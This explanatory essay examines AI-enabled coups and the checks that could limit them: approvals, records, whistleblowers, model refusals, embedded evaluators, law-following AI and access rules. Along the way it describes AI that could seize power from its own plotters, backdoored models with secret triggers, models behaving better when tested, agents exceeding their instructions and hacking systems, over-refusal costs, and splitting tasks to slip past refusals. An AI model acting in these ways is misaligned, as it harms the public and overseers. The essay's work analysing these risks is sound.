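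That reply depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster. It also assumes that the rival can't copy or steal anything from the leader, yet in 2026 open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only months. Hadshar says a company could build a robot army quickly and secretly only after a very large intelligence explosion.

A head of state's plan to seize power would not depend on one AI company being ahead of the others. A president could buy equally good AI from several competing firms and make all of it personally loyal, unless the firms refused together. Competition between AI companies therefore protects a country better from the head of one of those companies than from its own government.

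### Why almost everyone might fail to stop it

Very few people would gain from a dictatorship run with AI. Ordinary voters would lose power, and so would billionaires, generals and rival executives, who have the money and contacts to fight back. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, even though some people there would surely like to rule.

Hadshar replies that people often fail to act on a shared interest. A sudden coup might leave them no time to respond. In a slower process, they might not notice what was happening, or might worry more about war and unemployment. They might also struggle to tell ordinary lobbying from a permanent loss of power. A group that controlled enormous wealth could also buy off many potential opponents.

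All of this is possible, but it makes the prediction hard to test. If events move fast, people have no time to react, and if events move slowly, people are too confused or distracted, so it is unclear what kind of resistance would count as evidence against the prediction. A slow takeover could also include failed attempts that would alert people. An early failure would probably lead other countries to restrict military AI.

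Forethought counts on leaders to oppose a power grab together, because those who don't know which of them might one day be able to seize power all have a reason to support safeguards now. It also expects that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy chance. If so, modest obstacles could work better against them than against someone determined to take power.

### AI that keeps power for itself

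Forethought accepts the objection that AI capable of taking over a state might not hand it to the people who ordered the takeover. If the plotters didn't realise that their AI had aims of its own, the coup might succeed for a while, until the AI removed them too. Voters would lose their say in either case, so the objection is more about who would rule afterwards than about whether a coup could happen.

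The suspicion that their AI might turn on them could discourage plotters. Unreliable agents would also make a conspiracy harder to hide. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without permission, and investigators traced the attack back to them. A plotter whose agents did something similar might be exposed before the coup began.

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces coups as a risk that could be about as important as misaligned AI. Reducing one risk can increase the other, because AI that follows orders more reliably is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to someone who wants to give illegal orders. Training AI to refuse such orders would address both problems, though someone would have to decide what counts as illegal.

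### What existed at the end of 2026

The claims about people hold today, since every government still depends on their cooperation. The claims about AI hold only in part.

| What the argument requires | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does officials' work | Agents that completed many computer tasks of a few hours | Agents that could run a ministry for months without people |
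| AI that does soldiers' work | Agents that could take over simulated computer networks | Machines that could hold a city without human crews and repair staff |
| AI that openly obeys a few people | Models that usually did what users asked | Dependable obedience: Claude refused some government requests, and other agents exceeded their instructions |
| AI with a secret loyalty | Experimental models that hid their aims | A known case of such loyalty in a widely used model |
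| Exclusive access to far stronger AI | Leads of several months and restricted cyber abilities | A lead large enough to overpower a state |

The cyber results come closest to what Forethought described, but nobody was defending the simulated networks. A coup by hacking would also require autonomous weapons worth hijacking. People still took part in all of Anthropic's AI research, so anyone trying to insert a secret loyalty into a model there would probably have had to deceive colleagues as well as inspectors.

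Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its current level. She would expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but not an unprecedented amount. Her worry, like Forethought's, is therefore about more capable future AI.

The show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, mention an estimated likelihood of 10% over the next 30 years. That averages about 0.35% a year, but the risk should be close to zero while armies and ministries depend on people, and could rise quickly once they don't. No country has reached that point yet, so the 10% is a judgement made without similar past cases to draw on.

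## What checks could limit these risks, and what would they cost?

A group that wanted to seize power with AI would probably begin with smaller abuses, which are easier to stop. Suppose a director at a large AI developer plans to blackmail 200 politicians who want to regulate the company. He orders its agents to compile a file on each politician's debts, illnesses, love affairs and anonymous social media accounts. The agents do what he wants, so making AI more obedient would not protect anyone. Somebody inside the company would have to stop him, the agents would have to refuse, or outsiders would have to find out.

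### Approval, records and staff who speak up

The company could require several people to approve large uses of AI labour. The director would have to describe the job and its purpose, and the agents could not start until a lawyer, a security officer and a second director had agreed. If each of the three had a 20% chance of objecting, independently of the others, at least one would object about half the time. But if the director picked them himself or decided on their promotions, the chance of any objection could be close to zero.

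The size of a job is also a poor guide to the harm it could do. If an agent took five hours on each file, at the $22.50 an hour paid in Anthropic's April experiment, all 200 would cost $22,500. OpenAI's heaviest users each spent more than that on AI in a single day, so a rule for unusually large jobs would miss the files. The company would also need a rule about content, such as requiring approval for any search into the private lives of public officials, however cheap.

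Records could expose a director who went ahead without approval. The system would store every instruction with the name of the person who gave it, and send a copy to someone the director couldn't dismiss, such as a board committee. An investigator could then search the records for politicians' names. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, which draws largely on Forethought's report on coups, recommends this kind of monitoring inside AI companies.

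The director might split the work into harmless-looking pieces, as the GTG-1002 hackers did, or run it on an open-weight model at home. Records also help only if someone reads them in time. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. The case became public only shortly before mid-October. Complete records also have a drawback, because they would show a thief or a rival everything the company was working on.

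An engineer who noticed the searches could report them. If ten people knew about the project and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would is about 0.1%. If a safe way to report it and protection from dismissal raised each person's chance to 5%, the combined chance would be about 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show why protecting the few people who remain matters more as AI replaces their colleagues.

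Existing whistleblower protections may not cover the engineer. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and regulates the most advanced AI, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Files on 200 politicians would fall far short of that, so the engineer would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

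### Agents that refuse

Developers can also train the agents to refuse the director's requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the person uses a fair process, answers to anyone and acts openly. The director would fail all three tests. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance.

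In the simplest case, an agent reads the order, recognises that the files are meant for intimidation and declines. The director then has to find people to do the work, who might also refuse or talk to a journalist. But he could call the job "background research for meetings" and give each agent one politician's property records. No single agent would then have much reason to object.

He might also have access to a model without these rules. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which follow any instruction, for purposes such as testing. 80,000 Hours wants companies to restrict access to them. Otherwise the rules would apply to customers but not to the people who trained the model, who are best placed to abuse it. Senior staff could also rewrite the rules, which is a good reason to publish them and have outsiders check each new model against them.

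The rules have a mixed record in practice. Claude has refused requests from a US government agency, but the GTG-1002 hackers got around its rules, and the criminals who used ARTEX could turn to DeepSeek models with weaker safeguards. Inspection has limits too, because a model that behaves well in ordinary use could still have a secret loyalty. 80,000 Hours cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a secret trigger appeared, and this hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training.

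Refusals also obstruct honest work. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model to research politicians, and 100 of them want to intimidate someone. If the model refuses 80% of those 100 and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else, it turns away 80 abusers and 495 other people, such as journalists looking into corruption. A stricter model would stop more abusers, but it would also turn away more of these journalists and so protect dishonest politicians from scrutiny.

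### Should the law decide what AI refuses?

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense raises the best objection to model refusals, which is that they give a few companies a say in matters that voters and courts should decide. An official who refuses an order answers to a minister or a judge, but nobody elected the staff who write Claude's constitution. If a government depended on three companies' models and those models all refused to help carry out the same lawful policy, the companies would in effect have a veto over it.

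Developers could partly limit these risks by designing agents to obey the law even when their users order them not to, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI*. They call agents that would break the law for their users "AI henchmen". Under their proposal, legislators would set the limits and courts would settle disputes about them. O'Keefe and colleagues consider law-following design especially important for agents that work for governments.

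Whether a law-following agent would refuse to help the director would depend largely on where he worked. European data protection law heavily restricts secretly collecting information about people's health or political views, so the agent should refuse there. In the United States, where even the government can buy detailed personal data without a warrant, the agent might find no law against most of the job. Threatening a politician with the file would be a crime in either place, but an agent that only compiled it might never learn about the threat.

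Law-following AI is therefore a weaker check on abuses that the law permits, and a ruler who controls the legislature could legalise more of them. Anthropic's broader test of legitimacy covers such cases but leaves more to the company's judgement. As a reasonable compromise, legislators could set a minimum standard that every model must meet, and companies could publish any further refusals so that customers could choose another supplier. Governments would still have to decide what an agent should do when lawyers disagree, since few agents could wait months for a court to rule.

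### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's own procedures, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, which works inside a company with access like an employee's. But the argument applies even more strongly to the director, whose files have nothing to do with any released product.

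In October Anthropic started giving METR this kind of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors.

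If the director worked at Anthropic, a METR employee might ask how senior staff use internal agents, find the searches in the records and publish that. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's own practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may challenge these in public without revealing the redacted content. The director could still try to keep the files where METR can't look. METR can't see customer data or legally privileged information, so he might run the job through a customer's account or ask a company lawyer to supervise it.

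Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is a more doubtful choice as an independent check. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

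OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Apollo, for example, has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

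Suppose an engineer at OpenAI told Apollo about files on politicians. Apollo couldn't simply publish her account, but it could look for the files itself or report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something important. Such a report would at least warn the public that something was missing, though readers might not guess what.

A more basic problem is that the evaluators are mostly looking for models that misbehave, rather than people who misuse them. Apollo is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Such tests would not flag the director's agents, because the agents are following an order from a senior member of the company. Both teams could do excellent work and never come across the files. To catch him, a team would need permission to examine how the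 company's leaders use its agents.

There is still little evidence that embedding works. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, documented the attack on Hugging Face. Their work shows that outsiders can reconstruct an incident when a company lets them, but it came after the damage was done. The embedded teams have only just started, and the companies chose them.

### Buying from several suppliers

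A government or company that uses AI could also divide the work between several suppliers, but this makes misuse easier if the person in charge can give a job to whichever model agrees to do it. Suppose the director ran a government agency instead and had agents from three developers. If each developer's model had a 70% chance of refusing to compile the files, independently of the others, he would have about a 66% chance of finding one that agreed, compared with 30% if he had only one supplier.

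The result reverses if he needs agents from all three suppliers to cooperate. One supplier's agents might collect the information, while another's might approve access to the databases and a third's might check the records. He would then succeed less than 3% of the time. This protection would be weaker if the models tended to make the same mistakes.

So an organisation that wants protection from its own leaders has to give models from different suppliers separate powers, including the power to block a job. This costs more than one integrated system and slows the work down. It also means more legitimate jobs are blocked. If each of three models wrongly blocked 2% of them, about 6% would be blocked overall. The agency could accept that rate for searches of private data but probably not for answering routine letters.

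### Tracing an agent's work to a person

Suppose one of the politicians discovers her file and wants to sue. She first has to establish who was responsible for the agents. The director used several hundred, which started others and have since shut down, and some ran on another company's model.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a similar puzzle. A man accepts his assistant's offer to improve his slow internet connection. Agents from several companies work on it, and three months later the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The services involved say they stayed within his instructions or only passed on users' data. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the change.

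Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, run by AI agents but owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, sign contracts and defend itself in court. An agent could act for it only with a secure digital certificate, which would link the action to the owners. If data brokers had to demand such a certificate before selling personal records, the politician could trace the sales from her file to the director's company. The owners would be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

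The director could put a friend's name on the A-corp, or collect only public information, which would require no contract. He could also run an open-weight model on his own computer without a certificate. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, so a legislature would have to make the scheme compulsory. No country has tested it. The nearest precedent they cite is banking, where firms must identify their customers to help detect money laundering.

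Arbel and colleagues also want the law to penalise the A-corp itself, because agents may do harm that no person ordered or knew about. In their theory, its AI managers would obey the law to keep the money and computing power they need for their goals. That deterrent matters less in the director's case, because he gave the order and might escape punishment if the agents' company were fined instead. Arbel and colleagues also address the objection that letting AI-run companies accumulate wealth could worsen the gradual loss of human influence.

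Better tracing could make an abuse unprofitable even without higher penalties. If the files were worth $5 million to the company and it had a 10% chance of paying $20 million in damages, its expected loss would be $2 million, so it would still gain. If certificates raised the chance to 60%, the expected loss would be $12 million. The director might go ahead anyway if the company paid and he kept his job, so he should face a personal penalty too.

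Courts would also have to divide the blame between the user and the developer. Jay Clayton, who heads the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force, told an interviewer in October that companies are responsible if their AI products hack websites. That is sensible when agents act against instructions. But if developers also had to pay for any harm customers did with agents that followed instructions, they would have to monitor their customers much more closely. A developer's records of what everybody asks its AI could be as dangerous as the director's files.

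### The rules at the end of 2026

In the United States, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, a team inside each company checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator also checks it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord names no common auditor or testing method. It also focuses on threats such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons rather than on executives who misuse their own agents.

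The binding state laws are also narrow, focusing on catastrophic risks and serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including those from their internal use of AI. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act, which follows SB 53 closely, will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union has stronger powers over general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from their developers, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But these rules mainly apply once a company offers a model in the EU, so they don't cover a developer outside the EU that keeps its best model to itself. The AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, also exempts systems used only for military,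 defence or national security purposes, so it would hardly restrict the director if he ran an intelligence agency.

| Rule or commitment | Does a law require it? | Does it cover a developer's internal use? | Would it expose the director's files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Yes, for monitoring models and preventing certain threats | Only by chance |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | No | Yes, except for some protected data | Possibly |
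| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors | No | Yes, mainly for alignment and safeguards | Only by chance |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, for catastrophic risks | No, the harm is too small |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Mostly only if the model is also on the EU market | Probably not, though data protection law may apply |

Federal policy could still change. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report, so its report would be due around the beginning of February 2027. Clayton has said the force is considering mandatory incident reports. He coordinates the oversight of AI companies but is also the director of national intelligence, so he oversees some of the agencies most able to use AI for surveillance.

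The Justice Department announced a task force of its own in November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the task force will coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that misuse AI. The task force could prosecute the director if he worked for a company and broke the law, but the politicians would have less reason to count on that if he were a senior official in the same administration.

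### Who should get strong AI first?

Politicians and journalists would be better able to expose the director if they had AI as good as his. Sharing strong models widely would give them such AI, but would also help blackmailers and hackers. 80,000 Hours recommends spreading capabilities among many people and organisations, but warns that the dangers need careful weighing.

Restricting access to the strongest model makes attacks less frequent, but it increases the harm if one of the few with access abuses its position. Suppose one user in 100,000 would carry out a serious cyberattack with the model. If a million people could use it, ten would do so. If only 200 organisations had access and carried the same risk per user, the expected number of attackers would be 0.002. But those 200 would have a large advantage over everyone else, and the developer that chose them would have a larger one.

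Allowing too much or too little access to a model can be hard to reverse. A developer can't take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If it has been too strict, it can widen access later, but a group that had already used exclusive access to take over a government might never let anyone else correct the mistake.

Early access for defenders eases the conflict in cybersecurity. Project Glasswing's partners could repair widely used software before attackers had a similar model. The repairs then protected people who had no access to the model, because a repair is easy to share even when the model is not. Early access does less to limit the concentration of power, since most of the organisations Anthropic chose were already powerful, and it works only until open-weight models become similarly capable.

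Governments have also asked for early access. In June President Trump signed an order on voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the government would request a month of access before public release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft of the order. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. A month could help federal agencies prepare for new cyberattacks. But if legislators and courts have to wait for the public release, the executive will have access to each new model a month before the bodies that are supposed to check it.

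Forethought's report suggests sharing powerful AI with several parts of government, so that no single part has sole access. A legislature could require that its own investigators, the courts, the public auditor and the electoral commission get each model on the same day as the executive. On the assumptions above, adding 50 such bodies would increase the expected number of attackers by only 0.0005. The bodies would still need secure computers and trained staff, and the models might be easier to steal from them than from the developer.

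They could also manage without the most dangerous abilities. An auditor looking for the director's files has to read contracts, bills and millions of lines of records, but she doesn't need a model that can break into a bank. Developers could therefore share models that are good at reading and analysis and keep restricting their cyber abilities. Surveillance abilities are harder to separate out, because a model that can search an agency's records for abuse can also search a population's messages for dissidents.

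The auditor would need a legal right to see the records, because access alone would achieve little if the director could withhold them. Many countries would need a new law to grant this right, but it would require almost no computing. The auditor would also have to be independent of the director. A leader who claims to fear a rival's coup has a good excuse for appointing allies to supervise the AI companies, so the choice of auditors should also require the opposition's consent.
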